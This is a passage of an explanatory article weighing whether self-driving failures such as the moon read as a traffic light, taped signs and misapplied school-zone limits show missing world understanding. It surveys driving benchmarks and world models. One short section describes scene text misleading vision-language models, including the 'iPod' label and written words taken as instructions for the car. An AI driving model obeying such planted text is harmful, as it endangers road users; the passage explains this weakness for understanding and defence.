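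Other companies rely more heavily on a single network. Tesla, Wayve and Waabi are developing systems that turn sensor data directly into steering, and they describe these systems as capable of humanlike reasoning, according to Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026). Waymo's head of onboard software, Srikanth Thirumalai, told Axios that such systems did not meet the company's safety standard and that even the best models "still hallucinate", or invent things. Axios notes that the standards Waymo recommends also favour Waymo. Nedelea reports that Tesla says version 15 of FSD detects potholes and debris more reliably, but that claim doesn't cover signs.

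### NVIDIA's written reasons

*Alpamayo-R1* (2025), a paper from the chip company NVIDIA, tests more directly whether reasoning in text improves driving. The model writes a short explanation that links what is in the scene to a driving decision, and a second component turns the result into a path. At a junction where every road had a stop sign, for instance, it wrote that it was stopping for the sign and would give way to a black SUV and a white pickup truck.

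The researchers trained one version to produce only paths and another to write its reasons as well. Each version proposed six paths for the next six seconds, and the researchers measured how far, on average, the closest one was from the path the human driver took.

| Scenes | Paths only | Reasons and paths |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.83 m | 0.79 m |
| Difficult | 0.99 m | 0.87 m |

Reasoning helped most in difficult scenes, where it brought the model's path about 13 cm closer to the driver's. This measure is generous because it counts only the best of six paths, while a car has to choose one without knowing which is best. In a simulator, where the model controlled the car, the version with reasoning left the road 35 per cent less often and had 25 per cent fewer close encounters. These figures come from only 75 scenarios of 20 seconds each, and they don't separate errors with signs from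 other errors.

The paper also reports that models trained only to imitate example explanations can name causes that are not in the scene, or describe one action and plan another. To reduce this, the researchers rewarded the model when a simple program found that its planned path matched its explanation. This and other rewards improved agreement between explanation and path by 37 per cent, though an explanation that matches the path can still be wrong about the road.

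In August 2026 NVIDIA released Alpamayo 2 Super under a licence that lets carmakers adapt it for commercial use, according to TMTPost's Chinese news report *英伟达发布Alpamayo 2 Super自动驾驶模型*. A much smaller model, Alpamayo 2 Edge, followed in November. NVIDIA offers both for developers to build on, so their results do not show how any particular car on sale performs.

A system can drive well in a simulator without a language model. KE:SAI's *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026) describes a camera-only network with 68 million adjustable values, about a thirtieth as many as Alpamayo 2 Edge. The network trained in less than a day on eight processors and scored higher than Alpamayo 1 and 1.5 in NVIDIA's simulator. NVIDIA's comparison of two versions of the same model is therefore better evidence for the value of reasoning than comparisons between its models and other designs.

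### Models that predict what happens next

A world model is an internal representation that lets a system predict how a scene will change and how its own actions will affect it. Developers use world models to generate practice scenes. *The Waymo World Model* (Waymo, 2026) introduces one that generates camera and lidar images. In one demonstration, the simulation begins with a real event and continues with generated images as the car avoids a vehicle driving the wrong way.

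In Waymo's simulations, other vehicles react to what the car does, though only as realistically as the model predicts. In a recorded drive, they always repeat the same movements, so the recording can't show what would have happened if the car had braked earlier.

Waymo also calls the system behind its taxis a world model, since it predicts how other road users will behave. In principle, prediction could also keep a model from mistaking the moon for a traffic light, because a nearby light looks larger as the car approaches and the moon does not. There appears to be no published test of whether current driving models use this difference.

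### How a black picture exposes guessing

Xie, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?*, tested 12 models on DriveBench, a set of 20,498 questions and answers. The questions covered what nearby objects were doing, what they would do next and how the car should respond. The models received clear pictures, pictures with 15 kinds of damage, such as fog, darkness and a blocked lens, and completely black pictures. The table shows how often the models correctly answered three-choice questions about an object's movement.

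| | Clear picture | Black picture |
|---|---|---|
| People | 93.3% | Not tested |
| GPT-4o | 59.0% | 59.5% |
| Phi-3.5 | 56.5% | 58.5% |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 55.0% | 34.5% |
| Qwen2-VL, large version | 60.0% | 23.5% |

Random guessing would score about 33 per cent. GPT-4o could score higher without a picture because the questions named the camera and the object's position in the image, and an object in a certain place is more likely to be moving in a certain way. In the data Xie and colleagues used to build their test, 78.6 per cent of the answers about the car's own movement were "going straight", so they rebalanced the answers.

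A simple calculation separates the two sources of correct answers. Suppose a model gets the answer from the picture in a share *s* of the questions and guesses the rest, with the same success rate *b* as on black pictures. Its score on clear pictures is then *a* = *s* + (1 − *s*)*b*, which gives:

*s* = (*a* − *b*) / (1 − *b*)

For LLaVA-NeXT, *s* is (0.55 − 0.345)/0.655, or about 31 per cent, and for GPT-4o it is zero. Qwen's result is harder to interpret, because 23.5 per cent is worse than random guessing. The model may have declined to answer some questions, which would be the right response to a black picture.

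The calculation shows that GPT-4o's score of 59 per cent is not evidence that it was reading the road. The model may still have used some of the clear pictures, since it may have answered different questions correctly in the two tests. On the open questions, too, GPT-4o kept about 95 per cent of its score without a picture.

Damaged pictures gave a similar result. People became much less accurate, while most models' scores hardly changed. These steady scores don't necessarily mean the models are robust, because a model that makes little use of a clear picture will do about as well with a foggy one. The models could often name the type of damage when asked, but rarely mentioned it otherwise. When the question mentioned the darkness, GPT-4o's accuracy on dark pictures fell by 13 percentage points. Xie and colleagues found that such reminders made models more likely to say they could not tell.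 In a car, that caution could help detect degraded images.

Researchers can also change one thing in a picture and check whether a model's answer changes. Gangisetty, Singh and Jawahar (2026), in *Do VLMs Really Look at the Road?*, added fog, rain or snow to clear street scenes and asked six open models yes-or-no questions about driving. On ordinary pictures, the best models answered 76 to 78 per cent of the weather questions correctly. Yet adding bad weather changed only 13 to 39 per cent of answers, depending on the model. Some answers, such as whether the scene shows a junction, should stay the same in the rain, so an unchanged answer isn't always an error.

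The models' bias is clearer evidence that they were guessing. The smallest model, Moondream, was right 76 per cent of the time when the correct answer was yes and 46.5 per cent when it was no. It did well at night, when a driver usually should turn on the headlights and slow down, and badly on clear days. Five of the six models also scored near or below 50 per cent on negated weather questions, while Qwen2.5-VL scored 73 per cent. All six were small models that can run on a single graphics card, so larger ones may do better.

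### Rare events, unfamiliar rules and complicated signs

*Evaluating Video LLMs' Understanding of Corner Cases in Autonomous Driving* (Manalu, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 video models, including larger ones, on DashBench, which uses 1,709 dashcam clips of crashes, near misses and other rare events. Each model was given 16 frames per clip and asked about them in several ways. An answer counted as correct only if it identified the event's cause, the road users responsible and the timing.

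| Question | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 Flash | Qwen3-VL, largest version |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is unusual? | 20% | 32% | 19% |
| What is dangerous? | 37% | 35% | 20% |
| Describe the frames in detail | 31% | 30% | 17% |
| Is anything unusual or dangerous, and why? | 47% | 40% | 26% |

When asked whether a clip contained a rare event, GPT-5 said yes for 98 per cent of the clips. Every clip did contain one, so a model that always said yes would have scored 100 per cent. GPT-5's explanations, which are harder to guess, were right less than half the time. Many of the models' answers described the scene fluently but left out the hazard or included vehicles that did not exist.

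Training models specifically for driving did not consistently help, and showing them only the part of the clip with the event did not help much either. The clips lasted 7.7 seconds on average, and the models saw frames about half a second apart. A car at 50 km/h travels almost 7 m in that time, so a model given the full video might detect movements that fall between the frames.

A model also needs information about the local rules. *GeoDrive-Bench* (Ma, Xiao and Jiang, 2026) contains 5,053 questions about scenes from six countries, asked without naming the country. At a red light, for example, a driver may often turn right in the United States but generally not in Japan. Most errors came from missing knowledge of the rules, and giving the models the relevant rule corrected many of them. This is encouraging for signs such as those for Belgium's cycle streets, since a carmaker could supply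 the national rules as text. But accuracy dropped sharply when the supplied rule did not match the scene, because the models followed it anyway.

The same project gives some idea of how often a large model still misreads a scene. The researchers used Qwen3-VL to describe the scenes for the questions, and told it the country and where each object was. A check marked 11 per cent of the resulting questions as incorrect. The most common fault was the wrong traffic light state, at 42 per cent, followed by misidentified signs, at 18 per cent.

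Complicated signs remain difficult even when they fill the picture. In *SignReasoner* (2026), the best general model, InternVL3-78B, described 68 per cent of them correctly, with scores of 75 per cent for lane signs and 56 per cent for direction signs. A classifier would do better on a plain 30 sign, but it can't explain a sign that combines several arrows, destinations and restrictions unless someone has labelled that combination.

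### When the scene contains writing

A model that reads text can also be misled by it. In 2021 researchers at OpenAI stuck a paper label with the word "iPod" on an apple, and their model CLIP classified the apple as an iPod. CLIP had learned from captioned pictures, where a written word is often a good clue to what the picture shows.

Later research found that writing in a scene can also change a model's decisions, including in driving tasks. This weakness differs from the one sticker attacks exploit, because the model may read the words perfectly but wrongly treat them as instructions or facts that apply to the car, much as a car misapplies a speed limit meant for the exit.

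A car that ignored all writing would not have this weakness, but it would also miss the hours on a school-zone sign and a handwritten notice that the road is flooded. The model has to determine whether the words come from someone with authority over traffic. A separate safety check, like the one in Waymo's taxis, can reject a path that would cause a collision. The check is less useful against an unnecessary stop, which may not violate any physical limit or traffic law. No public report appears to describe such an attack on a production car.

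### How long a car can wait for an answer

A language model needs another round of calculation for each token, so a longer explanation takes more time. The table shows how far a car at 50 km/h travels before it has a new path.

| Model | Time per path | Distance travelled |
|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo-R1 | 99 milliseconds | 1.4 m |
| Alpamayo 2 Edge | 160 to 190 milliseconds | 2.2 to 2.6 m |
| Fast version of EMMA | 333 milliseconds | 4.6 m |

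These delays are short compared with the second and a half a driver may take to react, but to achieve them, developers had to use smaller models or cut back on written reasons. The fast version of EMMA leaves out the reasons. Alpamayo 2 Edge has only 2 billion adjustable values and writes reasons only when needed, according to NVIDIA's *Running AV Reasoning Models Within Onboard Compute and Latency Limits* (2026). Waymo's large models can't run in a car, so the company trains smaller ones to imitate them.

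A model that reasons only when necessary must first detect that a scene is unusual. The Tesla's detector classified the moon as an ordinary amber light. If the fast part of a system assigns high confidence to such a mistake, it may never trigger the slower reasoning that could correct it.

Waymo says vision-language models are too slow for real-time control and lack sufficient spatial awareness by themselves. *DrivingBench* (2026) offers some support for this, showing that a model can be very good at describing a road and still be unable to drive along it. It tested general-purpose models by letting them steer a real Toyota Corolla through a course marked with cones, using camera pictures and no special training. Claude Fable 5.1 completed 45 per cent of the course on its third attempt, while GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.6 failed at the first corner.

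### Which of the older failures remain?

Vision-language models can help most when the car has detected an object correctly but drawn the wrong conclusion from it, as with the lights on the truck, the stop sign on the billboard or the 30 zone in Brussels. The evidence is mainly developers' examples and tests in which giving the model the right rule improved its answers. Nobody has published error rates for the same car on the same roads with its language model switched on and off.

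Models that can describe a scene can't recover a sign that glare has erased from the picture. "The AI can only make sense of what it sees," Thirumalai told Axios. At best, a model can guess that a junction has a stop sign. Covered signs and calculated changes to a picture have also caused errors in large general models. The dashcam results suggest that these models often miss unusual events even when the events are in clear view.

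GPT-5, the best model in the dashcam test, dates from 2025, and newer models may well score higher. Researchers who test them should also ask the same questions with a black picture in place of the scene, because a model that knows more about traffic in general will also be better at guessing the answers.

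## Do the failures show a lack of understanding of the world?

Some of the failures do show a lack of understanding, but fewer than the headlines about the moon suggested. When the sun blinds a camera, the failure is almost no evidence either way, because knowledge of the world can't recover a sign the camera didn't capture. It is better evidence when a car recognises a school-zone limit and then obeys it at night, when it doesn't apply, although a gap in ordinary software could cause the same error.

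Testing the claim requires a definition of "understanding". In Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, mentions a philosopher who divided understanding into 25 types. For driving, a narrower meaning is enough. A car understands a scene to the extent that it uses knowledge of objects, causes, places and purposes to reject a wrong reading of a sign or light, or to apply a right one correctly.

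| Knowledge of | Example |
|---|---|
| Objects | A traffic light hangs from something and stays where it is |
| Causes | Tape on a sign changes the sign's appearance but not the speed limit |
| Places | An open highway does not have a traffic light every 50 m |
| Purposes | A school-zone limit protects children on their way to and from school |

An engineer can write a rule that gives the right result in one situation, so to count as understanding, the knowledge must also work in situations nobody prepared the car for. Mitchell makes a similar distinction with a student who has memorised the solution to a textbook problem and fails when the problem changes slightly. The definition leaves open whether a machine could ever understand anything the way a person does.

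### Missing common sense

*AI's challenge of understanding the world* (Mitchell, 2023) begins with the Tesla that kept braking for a stop sign on a billboard. Mitchell calls such errors "failures of understanding" because the car recognised the sign but not its context. She argues that people have mental models of the physical and social world that capture what causes what, not just what tends to occur together. A driver can use them to predict the result of an action or to imagine what would have happened without it.

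*Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2016) traces this ability to infancy. Small children already have some grasp of physics and of other people's goals and beliefs, and later learning builds on these models of cause and effect. People can also recombine what they know, so they need few examples to learn something new.

Marcus argues in *Face it, self-driving cars still haven't earned their stripes* that a driver who has hardly ever seen a parade can still work out that a street full of people means stopping and waiting. He thinks machine-learning systems only memorise their examples, so they will keep failing in unusual situations.

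Yann LeCun, whose company AMI Labs develops world models, says in *World Models* (2026) that a 17-year-old learns to drive in about 20 hours, yet nobody has built a level 5 car, one that can drive itself anywhere a person could. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) had already contrasted those 20 hours with the millions or billions of labelled examples that driving systems need.

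The 20 hours leave out everything the teenager learned before. LeCun estimates that a four-year-old has been awake for 16,000 hours and has received about 110 trillion bytes through the eyes, slightly more than the text used to train a typical large language model. He concludes that children build a model of the world from this experience. But the same figures could also mean that cars just need more and better video, so the comparison doesn't settle whether their failures show a lack of understanding.

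These critics agree on the problem more than on the solution. In *Generative AI's crippling and widespread failure to induce robust models*, Marcus wants software to keep explicit, lasting records of things and their properties and update them as events unfold, as a chess program keeps track of the board. LeCun wants a network to learn to predict the outcome of an action in abstract terms, without predicting every detail. Mitchell considers it an open question whether current methods will be enough.

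### Missing data

Many developers expect training to close the gap. In January 2026 Elon Musk wrote that safe unsupervised driving would take roughly 10 billion miles of training data, because reality has a "super long tail of complexity", according to Teslarati's *Tesla's Elon Musk*. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI software, says that a single network can learn even subtle value judgments from real driving (Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving*). Alex Kendall, the head of Wayve, emphasises varied training data. Training on data from several countries, vehicles and sensor sets lets the company's software adapt to a new place in weeks instead of years, according to Sequoia Capital's *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0*.

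Kendall also values world models, so the two camps disagree mainly about where such a model will come from. Quanta Magazine describes Google DeepMind and OpenAI as betting that one will form by itself in a network with enough varied training data, while LeCun thinks it requires a new design.

An experiment with the board game Othello shows that a small world model can form this way. As Mitchell recounts, researchers trained a network on 20 million sequences of legal moves, written as text, without giving it the rules or a description of the board. A second, simpler network could use the first network's internal values to work out which pieces stood on which squares. When the researchers altered those values, the predicted moves changed accordingly, so the first network was using its record of the board. Mitchell accepts the result but sees a large gap between a 64-square board and the real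 world.

Tesla has since passed Musk's mark. Carscoops reported that cars using FSD had driven more than 10.03 billion miles and that no unsupervised version was close. Musk had earlier suggested that 6 billion would be enough, according to Electrek. A wrong forecast doesn't refute the idea that data will solve the problem, since the right number may be higher, but if the number can always be raised, no failure can count against the idea.

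There is also a mathematical reason to expect slow progress. Mobileye's *why learning from data gets harder in the tail* explains that most driving is routine and each rare situation appears only a handful of times in the data. Suppose the second most common kind of odd situation is a quarter as frequent as the most common, the third a ninth, and the *k*th 1/*k*². Suppose also that a network can handle each kind after ten examples. The share of odd situations it can't handle is then inversely proportional to the square root of the distance driven, so cutting that share to a tenth takes 100 times as many miles.

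At the 29 million miles a day that Carscoops reports, going from 10 billion miles to a trillion would take more than 90 years. Simulation could shorten this, and so could a network that applied some of what it learned from one oddity to another. The two camps disagree mainly about whether networks can do that.

### Poor sensors and poor design

Engineers can also treat each failure as a fault to find and fix, without a theory of understanding. *Waymo's co-ceo presents on AI driving*, a forum member's notes on a talk, gives a version of this view. According to the notes, a car with several kinds of sensor is more likely to be very safe, while a car with only cameras may never be safer than a human driver. Networks also do better when engineers build in what people know about physics, traffic rules and human behaviour.

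ISO's safety standard similarly separates poor performance from an incomplete specification. But the structure Waymo's co-CEO recommends is itself knowledge of the world. The engineers supply this knowledge, and the car works well as long as they have anticipated the situation.

### Four errors compared

The table covers four errors, with the same questions for each. The sticker example is the strip of tape that made two Teslas read a 35 mph sign as 85 mph.

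| Error | Knowledge that would have prevented it | Simple rule | Would the rule work elsewhere? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moon taken for a traffic light | Nearby objects look larger as the car approaches | Reject lights that do not grow | Yes for the sun and lights on a truck, no for a billboard |
| 35 read as 85 | Ordinary streets do not have an 85 mph limit | List the possible limits for each type of road | Yes for absurd limits, no if 35 becomes 45 |
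| Sign lost in glare | None that would reveal the sign | Slow down when much of the picture is white | Partly, since fog needs a different measurement |
| School-zone limit obeyed at night | The limit protects children going to and from school | Compare the hours on the sign with the clock | Yes for similar signs, no for most other conditions |

In the moon case, the car's screen showed about a dozen traffic lights in a row on an open highway. Someone who saw only the screen would have known something was wrong without knowing anything about the moon. Marcus would probably count the picture on the screen as a small world model, because the software recorded objects and their positions and updated that record as the car moved. So the car had some world model but apparently lacked a check on whether the model's contents made sense.

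Adding low moons to the training pictures would probably fix this error too, but might do nothing for flags with red letters. Checking whether an object appears to grow as the car approaches covers more cases, because all nearby objects do. That check is common sense, but it also takes only a few lines of software, so the moon case fits the common-sense and engineering explanations about equally well.

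A driver who notices tape on a speed limit sign knows that the tape doesn't change the law. If the tape is too neat to notice, the driver can still reject a limit of 85 because it doesn't suit the street. Knowing the street doesn't help when a sticker turns 35 into 45, since both limits are believable.

More training data may not fix the errors that stickers cause, because altered pictures still fool large general models trained on far more images than any sign classifier. A lack of common sense may not fully explain these errors either, since those models can describe in detail what a stop sign is for and still misidentify an altered picture.

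A camera blinded by glare can't read a sign, but neither can a driver dazzled by the sun. *Second-Order Systematicity of Associative Learning* separates ability from circumstances with a similar example, in which a person whose view is blocked may still be able to read. A driver who can't see will usually slow down and lower the sun visor, and may remember that there is a junction ahead. FSD's late or missing warnings in the crashes that NHTSA reviewed are therefore better evidence of a lack of understanding than its missed detections. But even this fault has a mainly technical remedy, since a program can detect glare by counting white pixels without any idea of what the sun is.

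In the Queensland school zone case, FSD apparently read the number on the sign correctly but used it incorrectly.

The car may still fail simply because Tesla never built a function for Queensland's time-restricted signs. A program that compares the posted hours with the clock would get the limit right without any concept of a school. It would fail at signs in some American states that apply the limit "when children are present", because those signs give no hours. A driver who knows the purpose of the limit can obey both kinds of sign. That driver also knows to slow down when the panel is unreadable, because slowing down needlessly at night does much less harm than driving past a school at full speed as lessons end.

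### How much one error proves

An error is evidence of missing knowledge only if it is more likely in a system without that knowledge than in one that has it. Bayes' theorem puts this as a multiplication:

odds after the error = odds before × P(error | knowledge missing) / P(error | knowledge present)

Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that a system lacks the relevant knowledge. If its camera is fully blinded, the system misses the sign about 99 per cent of the time whether or not it has that knowledge. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and after a miss the probability that the knowledge is missing is still 50 per cent.

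For the school zone, suppose a system that lacks the knowledge makes the error 90 per cent of the time, and one that has it makes the error 30 per cent of the time, perhaps because of a faulty map or a clock that nobody connected to the speed control. The error is three times as likely in the first system, so the probability that the knowledge is missing rises to 75 per cent. These numbers are invented, but any reasonable choice would make the misapplied sign the stronger evidence, though it still leaves considerable doubt.

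### Competence and performance

Psychologists and linguists distinguish a system's competence, what it can do, from its performance, what it does on a given occasion. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, argues that people who compare humans with machines often neglect this distinction. Babies, for example, have some knowledge of falling objects, since they stare longer at an object floating in the air than at one resting on a surface. But they drop their favourite toys because their hands are clumsy, which can make them seem to know nothing about gravity.

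Sometimes a fairer test confirms the failure. Chimpanzees raised among people do not learn to speak, perhaps because they have the wrong vocal tract, so researchers taught a chimpanzee called Nim sign language. He learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar, which makes it more likely that chimpanzees lack the ability to learn a human language.

Firestone proposes three ways to make such tests fairer for machines:

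- Give the machine human limits. Blurring a network's input the way the eye does, as Elsayed and colleagues did, produces altered pictures that also mislead people.
- Give people the machine's limits. Some networks label meaningless patterns "crossword puzzle" or "bagel". When people had to choose from the network's labels, they agreed with it more often than chance would predict.
- Adapt the task to each. People recognise an object in a small piece of a photograph until the piece shrinks below a certain size, when they suddenly fail. Networks seemed to decline gradually, until researchers let them use pieces selected for networks, and then they failed just as suddenly.

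Mistaking the moon for an amber light is weaker evidence of a lack of understanding by these standards. If people had a fifth of a second to label a blurry yellow disc 20 pixels wide, and the only choices were a red, amber or green light, most would presumably choose amber. That would make the error reasonable for the detector but not for the whole car, which could also use many frames, a map and its own speed.

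Even a failure that appears in a fair test may not be permanent. Firestone's example is judging whether two shapes are the same, which is easy for people. Nine networks scored at or near chance on this task, although they could easily tell whether one shape was inside another. Some researchers concluded from such results that networks needed feedback connections for visual reasoning, but Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines*, found that networks might not need them.

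People also misperceive things they understand. The moon looks larger near the horizon than high in the sky, though it spans about half a degree in both places. Astronomers know this and still see a larger moon. So a strange perception does not prove a lack of understanding, but it becomes worrying when nothing stops the system from acting on it. It is unclear from the 2021 clip whether the Tesla acted on its mistake.

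Critics may also be comparing cars with an idealized human driver. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* uses the term "anthropofabulation" for judging nonhuman performance against an inflated idea of human ability. Real drivers miss signs, daydream and speed past schools. If ordinary drivers make an error just as often as a car does, it is unfair to treat that error as proof that the car lacks understanding.

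### What good driving proves

One bad error proves little about whether a car understands the world, and a good safety record doesn't settle the question either. Electrek reports Tesla's figures of one major collision per 5.3 million miles with FSD and one per 660,000 miles for the average American driver, an eightfold difference. Experts have long criticised the method behind these figures.

Even a fair figure would be weak evidence about understanding, because most miles are routine and a system can drive them without understanding the world. MIT's *Despite its impressive output, generative AI doesn't have a coherent understanding* (2024) describes a model that gave nearly perfect driving directions through New York without forming an accurate map of the city. According to Brodsky's *How smart is machine intelligence?*, the model failed badly when simple detours were added. Its average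 accuracy on ordinary routes had hidden the problem.

For passengers, how often a car crashes on average still matters more than whether it understands traffic.

### Which errors, and not just how many

People who suspect a lack of understanding can reply that they never relied on one error or on the total. They rely on the pattern. Suppose a driver and a car each misread 10 of the same 100 signs. A standard measure of whether they make the same mistakes is

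κ = (*o* − *e*) / (1 − *e*)

where *o* is the share of signs on which both are right or both are wrong, and *e* is the share expected by chance, here 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. If they misread the same ten signs, *o* is 1 and κ is 1. If they have no errors in common, *o* is 0.80 and κ is −0.11. Both cases have 90 per cent accuracy, but in the second the car fails where the driver succeeds, which suggests that it reads signs in a different way.

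Mitchell recommends this kind of analysis in her lecture *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, and adds that correct answers need checking too. Her group gave people and three AI models puzzles that involved finding the rule that changes one coloured grid into another. When they produced the right grid, people stated the intended rule about 90 per cent of the time, and the models about 70 per cent. In the remaining cases, the models relied on a wrong rule or on an accidental feature, such as the code numbers for the colours.

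The production cars' errors form a pattern. FSD has had trouble with Belgian cycle streets and Queensland school zones, and Waymo's taxis have had trouble with school buses, closed lanes and police officers. Most of these situations were in plain view, and handling them depended on knowing what a sign, a cone or a gesture was for. In the earlier calculation, if the same car also failed at several differently worded school signs, the ratio might be 16 (0.80 to 0.05), which would raise the probability of missing knowledge to 94 per cent.

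However, a missing rule would produce the same pattern, because a system with no rule for cycle streets would fail at all of them. A system's behavior after a fix is more revealing. Waymo's taxis again entered closed freeway lanes within days of the update meant to keep them out. The fix seems not to have carried over to a slightly different closure, though the update may simply have been faulty.

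### Experiments that would separate the explanations

In a simulator, researchers can bypass the cameras and give the driving software the true position of every object and the exact text of every sign. Any remaining error can't come from glare, stickers or a poor detector. This test is the cleanest way to find out how many failures are sensor faults, and a developer could run it on recorded cases such as the Queensland school zones.

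A second experiment would test whether learning carries over from one kind of look-alike to another. Developers could collect ten kinds, add pictures of five to the training data, and measure errors on the other five as they add more pictures. Alcorn and colleagues found little carry-over between objects in 2018, but current networks are much larger and learn from more varied pictures.

Researchers could also change the rules instead of the pictures, as the New York detours did. They might put up a school sign with unfamiliar wording, or close a lane with barrels instead of cones, without retraining the car.

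| Experiment | If common sense is missing | If data is missing | If the fault lies in sensors or design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect information about the scene | Misapplied signs remain | They remain until training covers them | Sensor errors vanish, and added rules remove the rest |
| Training on five look-alikes, testing on five others | Little improvement on the others | Steady improvement as data grows | A check for growth or a lidar does as well |
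| Unfamiliar sign or closure | Failure even after much more training | Success with enough varied training | Failure until someone writes a rule |

The last experiment can't separate missing common sense from missing rules unless researchers repeat it after each repair. The engineering explanation becomes less convincing if each new rule fixes only its own case and new cases keep appearing. If new cases soon stop appearing, engineers can build a good car without a theory of understanding.

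Researchers with access to a car's network could use the method from the Othello study to look for an internal value that represents whether a school-zone limit is in force, change it, and see whether the car's speed changes. If that value also responded correctly to the hour, school holidays and the presence of children, the car would meet much of the definition above. Only the manufacturers can run this test on the cars they sell, and none appears to have published one.
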